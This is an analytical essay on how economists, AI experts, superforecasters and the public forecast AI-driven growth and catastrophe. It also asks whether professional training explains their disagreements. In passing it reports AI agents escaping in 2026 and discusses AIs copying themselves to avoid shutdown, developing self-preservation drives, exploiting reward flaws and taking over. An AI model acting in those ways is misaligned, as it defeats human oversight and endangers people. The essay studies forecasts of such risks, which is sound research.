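The median computer scientist thought rapid AI less likely than the median economist did, but expected it to bring more growth. This nearly reverses the usual story, in which computer scientists have high hopes for the technology and economists doubt it will arrive. In both surveys, economists expected less growth from rapid AI than AI experts did, so that difference is probably real. The two groups' overall forecasts differ little because most respondents consider rapid AI unlikely.

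Superforecasters initially expected somewhat less AI progress than the experts. Their forecasts were lower in 26% of cases and higher in only 4%. For example, the median superforecaster expected robotaxis to provide 8% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, compared with 20% for the median expert. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that when panellists answered a question from the first survey again, superforecasters changed their answers the most, so gaps between groups can apparently shift within about a year even when their members' professions stay the same.

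### A question that measured something else

Murphy and colleagues described one of their results as a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. But the question asked what percentage of panellists would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of progress. An answer of 23% could come from someone who felt certain that progress would be moderate but expected 23% of the panel to call it rapid, or from someone who saw a 23% chance that the whole panel would call it rapid.

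Readers pointed out the mistake, and the institute corrected the report and its launch announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. The 23% shows roughly how experts thought their colleagues would vote, and it isn't a probability. The growth survey doesn't have this flaw, because Karger and colleagues asked for the probability of each scenario.

### Why finding no difference doesn't prove agreement

Small samples can miss real differences between groups. Suppose 45% of all AI industry employees and 30% of all economists expect some milestone by 2030. A survey of 70 people from each group would detect that difference less than half the time. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons between kinds of expert have limited statistical power. With 339 experts and 1,400 members of the public, a difference of the same size would almost always be statistically significant. This helps explain why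 experts and the public differed significantly on 91% of the forecasts.

The panel may also be missing the people with the most unusual views. Employees of leading AI labs made up 18% of the experts the organisers first aimed to recruit, but only 8% of those who responded. Just 20 panellists worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that has heavily funded AI safety, made up 14% of the intended group and 28% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for these imbalances and their main results stayed the same, but reweighting assumes that the lab employees who responded think like those who didn't.

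The growth survey may also have made people's forecasts more similar. Respondents could see a graph of past growth as they entered their forecasts, and Karger and colleagues suspect that some stuck too closely to it. If people in every group started from the same 2.4% and adjusted too little, their forecasts would be more alike than their beliefs.

### Forecasts that events have overtaken

In 2025 the median expert on the panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and a 20% chance by 2030. At the time, mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems. In November 2026, a proof produced with AI settled another, the Riemann hypothesis.

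Events with a 20% chance happen fairly often, so this one result doesn't show that the median expert was badly wrong. It does favour the quarter of experts who had said 50% or more for 2030, since they considered the event at least two and a half times as likely. The result also fits a pattern. Murphy and colleagues cite a 2022 tournament in which experts and superforecasters both significantly underestimated how far AI would progress by 2025, so agreement between groups doesn't guarantee accuracy.

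Other forecasts are harder to check. The median expert expected private investment in AI to reach $260 billion by 2030. That could still be right even though five American technology companies spent about $448 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, because the data series in the question leaves out that kind of spending.

AI's progress in mathematics has not made the economists' growth forecasts obsolete either. Based on the median answers in the growth survey, an economist who became certain of rapid AI progress would expect growth of 3.3% in 2025–29 instead of 2.5%. To expect much higher growth, she would also have to change her mind about economics.

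### Polls of economists

The Clark Center, at the University of Chicago's Booth business school, regularly polls prominent American economists. Karger and colleagues report that when the center asked them whether AI would substantially raise growth or unemployment over the next decade, most agreed that AI would raise productivity but were unsure by how much.

The center also polls macroeconomists with the *Financial Times*. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports the results from the end of November 2026. The macroeconomists expected growth to continue and most often expected the next recession to start in 2029 or later. They thought its most likely cause was a collapse in AI spending. They evidently took AI seriously, but as an investment boom that might end badly rather than as a technology that might transform growth.

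### Spokespeople and their professions

The public argument is much more polarised than these surveys. Dario Amodei has forecast growth of 10% to 15% a year. Even when told to assume rapid AI progress, the median AI expert in the growth survey saw only a 10% chance of growth above 6.5% in 2025–29. In August 2025, Elon Musk endorsed a prediction that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030. The median expert on the panel expected white-collar employment to grow 2% by then, slower than its recent trend.

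Spokespeople for two professions can disagree even if the professions hold the same range of views. Suppose growth forecasts in both professions centre on 4% and typically differ from it by 1 percentage point. The most optimistic of 50 AI researchers would then expect growth of a little over 6%, and the most sceptical of 50 economists a little under 2%. A journalist who interviewed only those two would report a gap of more than 4 points, even though the professions agree on average. Real spokespeople are probably even less typical, since striking forecasts attract attention and the heads of AI companies have investors to persuade.

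Employees of the leading companies might also expect faster growth because they know more, having used the unreleased models. The surveys included too few of those employees to show whether they agree with their chief executives or with everyone else.

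## Forecasts of catastrophe by superforecasters, economists and AI experts

Forecasts of an AI catastrophe vary far more than forecasts of growth. In the best-known comparison, the median AI specialist's estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was about eight times the median superforecaster's. Economists are largely missing from this evidence, because none of the main studies reports their answers separately.

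### The persuasion tournament

Researchers from the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports its first results. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. Economists were not a separate group, though an economist could have taken part as a superforecaster or a specialist.

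Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of specialists, and then joined mixed teams. At the end they read another team's summary of its arguments. The organisers could reward accuracy on questions about the next few years, but no one could be rewarded for correctly predicting human extinction. For distant events, they rewarded people for predicting what other participants would forecast. This gives people a reason to understand those who disagree with them, but it doesn't test which side is right.

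The table shows median forecasts for the period up to 2100. The specialists in the first two rows are those who worked on AI.

| | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Over 10% of people die within five years, any cause | 9% | 20% |

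Superforecasters gave lower figures in every row, so part of the gap reflects a general difference in how likely the two groups think disasters are. The gap was widest for extinction from AI. But the groups roughly agreed on how likely an AI catastrophe would be to kill everyone. Dividing the first row by the second gives about 18% for superforecasters and 25% for AI specialists. These ratios of medians are only a rough guide to individual forecasts, but they suggest that the groups mainly disagreed about whether AI would cause a catastrophe at all.

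Four months of discussion barely changed anyone's mind. Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They suspect that people look harder for confirming evidence when they won't soon be embarrassed by being wrong. The most worried participants may instead have expected the danger to arrive late, which is a more charitable explanation but doesn't account for why they also overestimated how much long-run AI risk other participants saw.

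### Twenty-two people and eight weeks

In April and May 2023, the institute tried again with fewer people and more time. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which had 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. The concerned participants were all specialists, recruited through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through the wider effective altruism movement. Because the organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, the gap between the groups is not an estimate of how far apart two professions are.

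The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Over the eight weeks, the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics caused little of that fall. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because AI risk had begun to get attention from politicians and the public after OpenAI released GPT-4.

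The project defined an existential catastrophe narrowly, as either human extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below a million, or its GDP below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left billions of people comfortable but powerless would not count. The gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues fear could therefore happen without making the sceptics' forecasts wrong.

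The organisers asked both groups to look for cruxes. A crux is a question, usually due to be resolved by 2030, whose answer would change someone's estimate of the risk by 2100. Good cruxes are hard to find, partly for a mathematical reason. Suppose a concerned person puts the risk at 25% and a sceptic at 1%, and both see a 20% chance of an alarming but contained AI accident that leads to strict regulation. The numbers below come from two illustrative cases that Rosenberg and colleagues give separately.

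| | Concerned | Sceptic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 25% | 1% | 24 points |
| If the accident happens (20%) | 6.2% | 3.4% | 2.8 points |
| If it doesn't (80%) | 29.7% | 0.4% | 29.3 points |

The probability-weighted average of the last two gaps is 24 points, the same as the gap now, because each person's present estimate is the average of the estimates they would hold after each answer. When two people agree on how likely an event is, they should not expect learning whether it happens to bring them closer on average. A crux can close the gap on average only if they disagree about it in advance, so that one of them will probably be surprised.

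One of the best questions the groups found for narrowing their disagreement was whether METR or a similar organisation would report before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown without help. Sceptics would worry more if such a report appeared, and the concerned group would worry less if none did. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%. The OpenAI agents' escape in July 2026 is relevant, but a single escape is far short of surviving without help.

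Otherwise, the two groups found different questions most useful. The concerned group's were mostly about progress in alignment, and the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. AI's economic effects over the next few years were not a strong crux for either group, so a decade of strong or weak productivity growth would have done little to settle their disagreement.

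### Agreement about the next thousand years

The two groups also disagreed little about whether very capable AI would arrive. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Similarly, in the growth survey, economists and AI experts disagreed mainly about the effects of rapid AI progress.

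The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The two groups also disagreed about how often AIs would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond to the danger.

The two groups' forecasts were much closer over a thousand years. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause at least one of several severe harms in that time, and the sceptics gave 30%. This question covered a longer period than the main one and also included milder outcomes, such as a halving of the population or a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10. Both differences may have brought the forecasts closer.

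Many sceptics considered even their own figures worrying. One wrote that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance. In Jones's model of safety spending, small risks can also justify a lot of effort, but in his main case only if the risk is above about 0.24%. The median sceptic's estimate of 0.12% is below that threshold and the concerned group's 20% is far above it, so the difference between them could matter a great deal for policy.

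### Who is relying on a long argument?

Rosenberg and colleagues found that the concerned group put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments were much use for forecasting. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the fact that the arrival of humans led to the extinction of large mammals on most continents.

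One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that this difference might have nothing to do with general habits of thought. The concerned participants might trust long arguments only about AI, which would look more like special pleading. Another reader suggested that the difference comes from the positions themselves, because people who expect the future to resemble the past can point to the past, while those who expect a break have to explain why. The project covered only one topic, so it can't settle this. To test it, the same people would have to forecast other subjects, including some where the sceptics predict a break.

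A third reader noticed that the concerned group began its own summary by saying that many things must go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics' summary of the concerned position left this out, although the organisers judged that both groups had summarised each other's arguments well. The omission is important because a long list of requirements lowers the probability of whichever outcome depends on them. If seven independent things, each with a 70% chance, must all happen for there to be a catastrophe, its probability is about 8%, but if they must all happen for humanity to survive, the probability of catastrophe is about 92%. Sceptics who distrust long arguments have usually assumed that catastrophe is the outcome with many requirements. Whether it is depends on what happens by default when AI becomes much more capable than people, which is what the two groups were arguing about.

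### Scoring the tournament

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with them. Four of the questions were about how well AI would do on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school students. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results AI later achieved.

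| | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. The same improvements in language models lay behind all four results, so the results were not independent. Multiplying the ratios in the table would favour the specialists' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1, which is too high. A ratio of 2 or 4 to 1, about what a single row gives, is closer to the weight of the evidence.

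Specialists predicted progress in green technology less accurately than superforecasters did. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median specialist 0.60 million. Specialists in both AI and green technology expected faster progress in their own field than superforecasters did, but only the AI specialists were more accurate.

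Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than assuming nothing would change or extending the current trend. The median of everybody's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but there was no evidence that it was more accurate than extending the trend.

Forecasters may be getting better at predicting AI. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that a separate survey's combined forecast for 2025 was about right on benchmarks, though too low on AI companies' revenue. But Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which covers a survey from late 2025, reports that AI's benchmark results had again exceeded most panellists' expectations.

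### Why past accuracy is weak evidence about extinction

The participants who were most accurate about the next few years disagreed about the end of the century. The correlation between short-run accuracy and forecasts of long-run risk was close to zero for every kind of risk that the Forecasting Research Institute reports. The specialists' better record on AI benchmarks therefore doesn't show that their 3% is better than the superforecasters' 0.38%, but it does count against low estimates of risk that depended on AI progressing slowly.

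Waiting until 2100 will not settle the disagreement either, because extinction would leave no one to compare the forecasts and survival would be only weak evidence for the superforecasters. Suppose someone in 2022 thought the specialists and the superforecasters equally likely to be right about extinction from AI. The specialists gave survival to 2100 a 97% chance and the superforecasters gave it 99.6%, so survival would raise the probability that the superforecasters were right from 50% to only 50.7%. Even for the two groups in the 2023 project, which put the risk of catastrophe at 20% and 0.12%, survival would raise the probability that the lower forecast was right from 50% to only about 56%.

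Small probabilities are also hard to check. If a forecaster gives rain a 70% chance on each of 100 days, anyone can count how often it rained. Checking whether events given a one-in-a-thousand chance happen that often would take several thousand such forecasts, and superforecasters earned their reputation on questions with much less extreme odds. Their 0.38% could easily be several times too high or too low without contradicting their records.

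A tournament can test forecasts of the steps on the way to a catastrophe. The next large group of questions from 2022 will have answers in 2030. On one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance and specialists a 9% chance that Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Later forecasts of smaller disasters offer a more direct test.

### The panel's forecasts of major risks

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which also answered the growth questions, turned to major risks between 19 May and 10 June 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results. The panellists considered a catastrophe directly caused by AI in which more than 10% of the people alive, or over 800 million, die within five years. They made separate forecasts for slow and rapid progress in AI up to 2030, in scenarios much like those of the growth survey. These are the median expert's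 answers:

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

A panellist who gave rapid progress a 20% chance, and thought the risk with moderate progress was between these figures, would put the overall chance by 2100 at 3.6% to 10%. That is lower than the 12% AI specialists gave in 2022 in answer to nearly the same question. But the two groups are made up of different people, and many of the panel's experts don't work on AI systems.

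Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause at 15% by 2100, and attributed about two thirds of that risk to AI. Assuming slow progress, AI's share was about 30%. Some panellists argued that AI would soon be involved in every route to catastrophe. If they are right, AI's share may rise partly because people start to count wars and epidemics as AI-related.

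Experts and superforecasters were much closer on a smaller disaster, an event driven by AI that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave it a 62% chance by the end of 2050 and the median superforecaster 70%, while the public's median was 35%. Experts and superforecasters both thought that if it happened at all, it had an even chance of happening by 2035, which implies a chance of roughly a third by that date. They most often imagined cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure.

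The superforecasters' higher figure suggests that they do take AI's dangers seriously. They expect AI to cause serious accidents, but in the 2022 tournament they doubted that it would kill hundreds of millions of people. The agent picture matters most in the step from 50 deaths to 800 million, because a failing power grid does limited damage before engineers repair it, unless something is working to stop them.

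The panel's median expert saw about a 25% chance that, if AI progressed rapidly, two of the eight democracies now among the ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. Experts and superforecasters gave even odds that the American, British or EU authorities would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models, but this didn't count as restricting an initial release because the company had already released them.

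The published results do not separate economists from the other experts. In the panel's first three rounds, Murphy and colleagues had 68 economists among their 339 experts, too few for the overall median to reveal the economists' views. If every economist had answered zero, the median would still be the answer of someone 37.5% of the way up the ranking of the remaining experts. The panel's median of 10% is therefore compatible with economists seeing almost no risk or more risk than anyone else.

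### What AI researchers answer when surveyed

Surveys reach far more AI researchers than tournaments do, though respondents usually spend minutes on a question instead of weeks. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

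The wording of the question had a large effect on the answers. Respondents asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment gave a median answer of 5%. Others, asked how likely this was to happen because people could not control advanced AI, gave a median of 10%. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Naming a mechanism probably made the danger easier to imagine. A difference of a few percentage points between two surveys may therefore come from how the questions were worded rather than from who answered them.

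*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes an experiment that put the first of these questions to 241 language models from 33 developers and compared their answers with those of the 1,321 researchers who had answered it. The models' typical figure was about twice the researchers' median. The language models' answers are weak evidence about the danger, because they learned from overlapping collections of human writing, which include much argument about this probability.

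Researchers give a different impression when they aren't asked for a probability. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that over 4,000 researchers in more than 90 countries answered the open question "What worries you most about AI?" Most named social problems more immediate than extinction. This is compatible with their probability estimates, since someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may still worry more about harms that are almost certain.

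Opinion seems to have moved towards caution more recently. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. A researcher can support a slowdown without expecting a catastrophe or making an extreme forecast. In Jones's example with 10% growth and a γ of 2, the largest acceptable risk of extinction was 4.9%, so a researcher who shared those assumptions and held the median view from 2023 would put the risk just over the limit.

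## Whether training causes the disagreement, and what follows if it does

The clearest difference between professions in the forecasting surveys is that economists expect less growth from rapid AI progress than AI experts do. The monthly panel found few other differences between groups of experts. Byrnes nevertheless blames economics courses for the way many economists think about AGI. He may be right about some economists, but professions can disagree for reasons other than what they teach.

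### Five explanations

A link between people's fields and their beliefs about AI could arise in at least five ways, and each predicts something different.

| Explanation | Example | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Training changes how people think | An economics student learns to look for an equilibrium | Students' views change during the course, and more than those of similar students elsewhere |
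| People choose fields that suit their outlook | Someone who expects society to change slowly is drawn to economics | New students already differ before their first lecture |
| Fields supply different information | Few economists have read about reward hacking, and few programmers about how slowly factories adopted electricity | The gap narrows when each group learns what the other knows |
| Employers and peers reward certain views | An AI company promotes people who expect fast progress | People change their views when they change jobs, or say something different in private |
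| Fields compare AI with different past cases | Economists think of electricity, and AI safety researchers of humans displacing other animals | The gap narrows when everyone forecasts from the same cases |

Several of these could be true at once. A course that teaches students to think about equilibrium probably also teaches them the history of electricity.

Training can't explain all of the disagreement, because people with similar backgrounds disagree too. Fortune (2026) reports that Acemoglu and his former colleague Erik Brynjolfsson, both economists, disagree sharply about how much AI will raise productivity. Epoch AI recorded a debate between two of its researchers, whose estimates of when AI would reach important milestones differed by a factor of two or three.

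### Does studying economics make people less cooperative?

Economists have spent decades trying to separate the effects of teaching and selection on a different trait, selfishness. In 1993, *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, by Frank, Gilovich and Regan, reported an experiment in which students played a prisoner's dilemma for real money. Economics majors defected, choosing the option that was better for themselves and worse for their partner, 60% of the time, compared with 39% for other students. Part of the gap arose because men defected more often and more of the economics majors were men, but about 17 percentage points remained after the researchers controlled for sex and other differences. When students could promise to cooperate, the gap almost disappeared.

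This result can't show whether economics courses made the students less cooperative, so Frank and colleagues compared students at different stages of their degrees. In games without promises, economics majors defected more often than other students, by about 15 percentage points in the first two years of the degree and about 29 in the last two. The gap was wider in the later years because older students of other subjects cooperated more than younger ones, while older and younger economics majors behaved much the same.

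They also asked the same students at the start and end of a term whether they would return lost money or report a billing error. Answers became more cynical in a class whose economics teacher emphasised the prisoner's dilemma, but not in a class whose economics teacher emphasised it less. This suggests that some kinds of teaching matter, though students who answer a questionnaire differently may not behave differently.

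*Are Political Economists Selfish and Indoctrinated?* (Frey and Meier, 2003) used better data. Every semester, the University of Zurich asked all its students whether they wanted to give a few francs to two funds, one for needy students and one for foreign students. The data covered 96,783 decisions by 28,586 students. About 62% of economics and business students gave to at least one fund, compared with 69% of other students. Economics students were already less generous before their first lecture.

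Frey and Meier found no sign that studying economics reduced giving when they compared each student only with that student's own earlier decisions. A comparison between groups had suggested that it did, because economics students in the later part of their degree gave less often than the behaviour of beginners and of other students would predict. But many students failed an examination between the two parts of the degree, so the later group was not simply the earlier group a few years on. The initial difference came almost entirely from students who later specialised in business. Among students whose early decisions Frey and Meier could see, 61% of those who later specialised in business gave, compared with 73% of those who later specialised in economics.

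Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1996), in *Do Economists Make Bad Citizens?*, conceded that field experiments and classroom surveys were ambiguous. They still thought training likely had an effect, because it encourages people to expect selfishness from others, and people who expect a partner to defect usually defect themselves. Byrnes, in his case against economics courses, likewise describes a plausible way for teaching to change beliefs but doesn't measure whether it does.

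More recent results also conflict. Sundemo and Löfgren (2025), in *Do business and economics studies erode prosocial values?*, followed more than 900 business and economics students and found that they became less prosocial than a comparison group, with younger students changing more. Petersen, Sonnabend and Weibler (2025), in *Do Fields of Study Shape Social Preferences?*, asked 218 students in Berlin to divide money with a stranger. New business students were about twice as likely as new social work students to keep everything, and final-term business students about three times as likely. Petersen and colleagues attribute the final gap about equally to selection and teaching. But they compared different people at the start and end of the degree, as Frey and Meier did in their initially misleading comparison.

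Petersen and colleagues also cite a Chinese study by Chen and colleagues that used cut-offs in college admissions. Students just above and just below a cut-off are nearly alike, so the cut-off assigns them to subjects almost at random. Chen and colleagues found no difference in behaviour between those who studied economics and those who didn't. Overall, the evidence for selection is stronger than the evidence for teaching, though teaching may have an effect in some courses and not others.

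A comparable study of AI would ask students what they expected from AI before their first lecture in economics or computer science, then ask the same students again several years later. None of the surveys and tournaments by Karger, Murphy, Grace and their colleagues did this. Murphy's panel questions the same people repeatedly, but they had already chosen their fields when it began. These studies can show that economists and AI experts differ, but not whether their training changed their expectations or people with different expectations chose different fields.

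The Berlin study suggests another difficulty. Final-term business students were more selfish in the games than new ones, but the two groups answered questions about their broader values in much the same way. Similarly, an economist who forecasts 3.5% growth under rapid AI progress might be applying a model she learned as a student, even though she is privately much less sure that it covers such a case.

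### Two views of AI within one discipline

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with experience in machine learning, mostly academics. Their beliefs tended to fall into two groups. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future AIs would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect advanced AIs to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and to think researchers should worry about catastrophe.

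Field's respondents worked on AI, and they were divided on whether future AIs will be tools without their own goals, with 37% agreeing. This tool view has a lot in common with the economic picture, so a background in computer science doesn't commit anyone to the agent picture.

However, the respondents did not form two separate camps. In the survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

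Field suspects that many sceptics don't know the research on AI safety. Only 21% of respondents knew the idea of instrumental convergence well or fairly well. Among people familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI more capable than its supervisors), 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

This fits the explanation that people disagree because they have different information, but worry could also lead people to read about safety. Either way, the links are weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was 0.23, so each accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. The most concerned respondents were also slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic could equally say that they worry because they know too little about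 how AI works.

Field included a small experiment that could have helped show whether training causes the disagreement. He randomly gave each respondent one of four texts, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article about AI. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but he could not show that the texts had any effect. Only 87 people got that far, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. A few minutes of reading is also a poor substitute for years of training.

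His sample has other weaknesses. About 10% of the people he contacted replied, and those already interested in AI safety may have been more willing to reply. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship during which he ran the survey.

### Different starting beliefs

In Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), a sceptic of explosive growth asks why years of debate have changed so few minds. One example is the 2022 tournament, where participants estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. After months of exchanging arguments, the median superforecaster's estimate had fallen from 5% to 2.5%, while the median AI expert's was still 25%. The more intensive collaboration in 2023 did little to bring people's views closer.

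The essay's explanation is that the arguments on both sides are weak. Only strong evidence should change people's minds much, so they stay close to their starting beliefs, which come from a lifetime of experience almost unrelated to AI. For example, someone who doesn't know which of a growth model's assumptions are right learns little from its results.

Weak evidence can leave people far apart. Suppose both sides see something that is twice as likely if explosive growth is coming as if it isn't. Someone who starts at 2.5% should move to about 5%, and someone who starts at 25% should move to 40%. To move the first person from 2.5% to 25%, the evidence would have to be 13 times as likely if explosive growth is coming as if it isn't.

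This is a good explanation of why the debate has stalled, but people can also ignore strong arguments, and the failure to persuade would look the same. The explanation doesn't settle whether training is responsible, because a lifetime of experience includes a degree and a career. The tournament is also limited evidence about economists, since it compared AI experts with superforecasters.

Others trace the disagreement to particular economic assumptions. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes it largely to economists' belief in bottlenecks. AI Frontiers attributes the range of growth forecasts to three assumptions and says the predictions these assumptions make can already be tested. If that is right, a few years of data should bring the two sides closer. But people's starting beliefs may well determine which assumptions seem natural to them and how much contrary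 data it takes for them to give those assumptions up.

### Is a belief less credible if it came from training?

The philosopher G. A. Cohen studied at Oxford, where he came to accept a distinction between statements true purely because of what their words mean and those true because of how the world is. Many of his contemporaries at Harvard rejected it. He suspected that he would have rejected it too if he had gone there, and having gone to Oxford was no reason to think the distinction was sound.

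An economist who expects people to stay in control of AI could have the same worry. Philosophers call an argument that undermines a belief by explaining where it came from a debunking argument. Hers would go like this:

1. She believes that people will stay in control because she trained as an economist.
2. Her training would have led her to believe this whether or not it was true.
3. If the cause of a belief has no connection with its truth, she should be less confident in it, unless she has independent support.
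4. She has no independent support.
5. Therefore, she should be less confident.

The first premise is a factual claim of the kind that the studies of economics students tried to test, and the agreement of many economists with her isn't enough to establish it. The third premise is plausible. If she learned that a coin toss had decided which view her textbooks would teach, she should trust the textbooks less.

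The second premise is the most doubtful. A doctor believes that germs cause disease because she went to medical school, and might have believed something else if she had trained as a faith healer. That gives her no reason to doubt the belief, because medical schools teach it in response to evidence and would probably teach something else if the evidence were different. Training can be a source of knowledge, and for most specialised subjects it is the main one.

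Teaching is evidence for a claim only to the extent that it depends on whether the claim is true. Suppose economics departments would have a 90% chance of teaching that people will keep control if that is true, and a 45% chance if it is false. Someone who starts out 50% confident that people will keep control should raise her confidence to 67% when she learns that departments teach this. If the chance is 90% either way, the teaching should not change her confidence.

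By this standard, training deserves trust on some questions about AI and much less on others. Economists have studied how slowly firms adopted earlier technologies, so facts could have corrected their expectation that AI will spread slowly. In their growth models, they usually also assume that machines remain somebody's property, but they have had no chance to test that assumption on machines more capable than people. Computer scientists have often watched systems exploit flaws in their rewards, but they have never encountered a system that could overpower humanity.

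Whether a disagreement between fields gives either side reason to doubt its view also depends on what explains the disagreement. If economists and computer scientists disagree because they have different information, they can share it, and neither group has a special reason to doubt itself. If employers reward a view because it attracts investors or pleases colleagues, the debunking argument is much stronger, since a false view could bring the same rewards. A similar worry arises if the fields attract people with different temperaments, because how cautious or excitable someone is doesn't depend on how dangerous AI is.

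The argument applies equally to economists who think people will stay in control and to AI safety researchers who think people will lose it. Ferguson (2026), in *Those Who Most Need to Understand AI Don't Get It*, calls young technologists too optimistic about AI's benefits and accuses mainstream economists of tunnel vision. Anyone who uses training to dismiss the other side's view has to explain why their own training is more reliable, which requires arguments about AI itself. If neither side can do that, both should be less confident. Concluding that the danger is small would be a mistake, because that is one of the views in dispute.

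### When equally capable people disagree

Someone might examine her training, remain confident, and still wonder why equally capable people disagree with her. Philosophers call such people her epistemic peers, meaning that they have roughly the same evidence as she does and judge it about as well.

On conciliatory accounts of disagreement, someone who disagrees with her peers should move towards their view. Suppose two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads, and one calculates that each owes $43 while the other calculates $45. If they are usually equally accurate, neither has a good reason to think the other made the mistake, so both should become much less sure of their answers.

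People who accept this advice still have to decide what meeting in the middle means. In the 2023 collaboration, the concerned group ended at a 20% risk of catastrophe and the sceptics at 0.12%. The average of those probabilities is about 10%, while the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a probability of about 1.7%. The largest acceptable risk in Jones's example, 4.9%, lies between the two, so the choice of average could determine whether to go ahead.

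On steadfast accounts, a person who has judged the evidence correctly may keep her view even when a peer disagrees. If two friends do the same sum and get different answers, the one who did it correctly still has good reason to believe hers. But the friend who got it wrong feels just as sure, so the advice is hard to follow without already knowing who is right.

Both accounts become harder to apply when people disagree about what counts as evidence. The friends can check their answers with a calculator, which both trust. An economist may give a lot of weight to calm financial markets and steady productivity figures, and little to an argument about a machine that doesn't exist yet. A safety researcher may do the opposite. Each can then doubt that the other is a peer, because the other seems to keep misjudging the evidence.

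The conciliationist philosopher Adam Elga says that people should judge whether someone is a peer without relying on their own views about the disputed question. He accepts that this may be impossible when a dispute involves many connected issues, because setting them all aside leaves too little to go on. His view then doesn't require anyone to revise their opinion. Stricter conciliationists reply that someone with no independent reason to think the other person less reliable has no independent reason to favour her own view either. A steadfast economist can keep her standards of evidence if they are good, but if her training gave her bad standards, she will use them to conclude that her training was fine.

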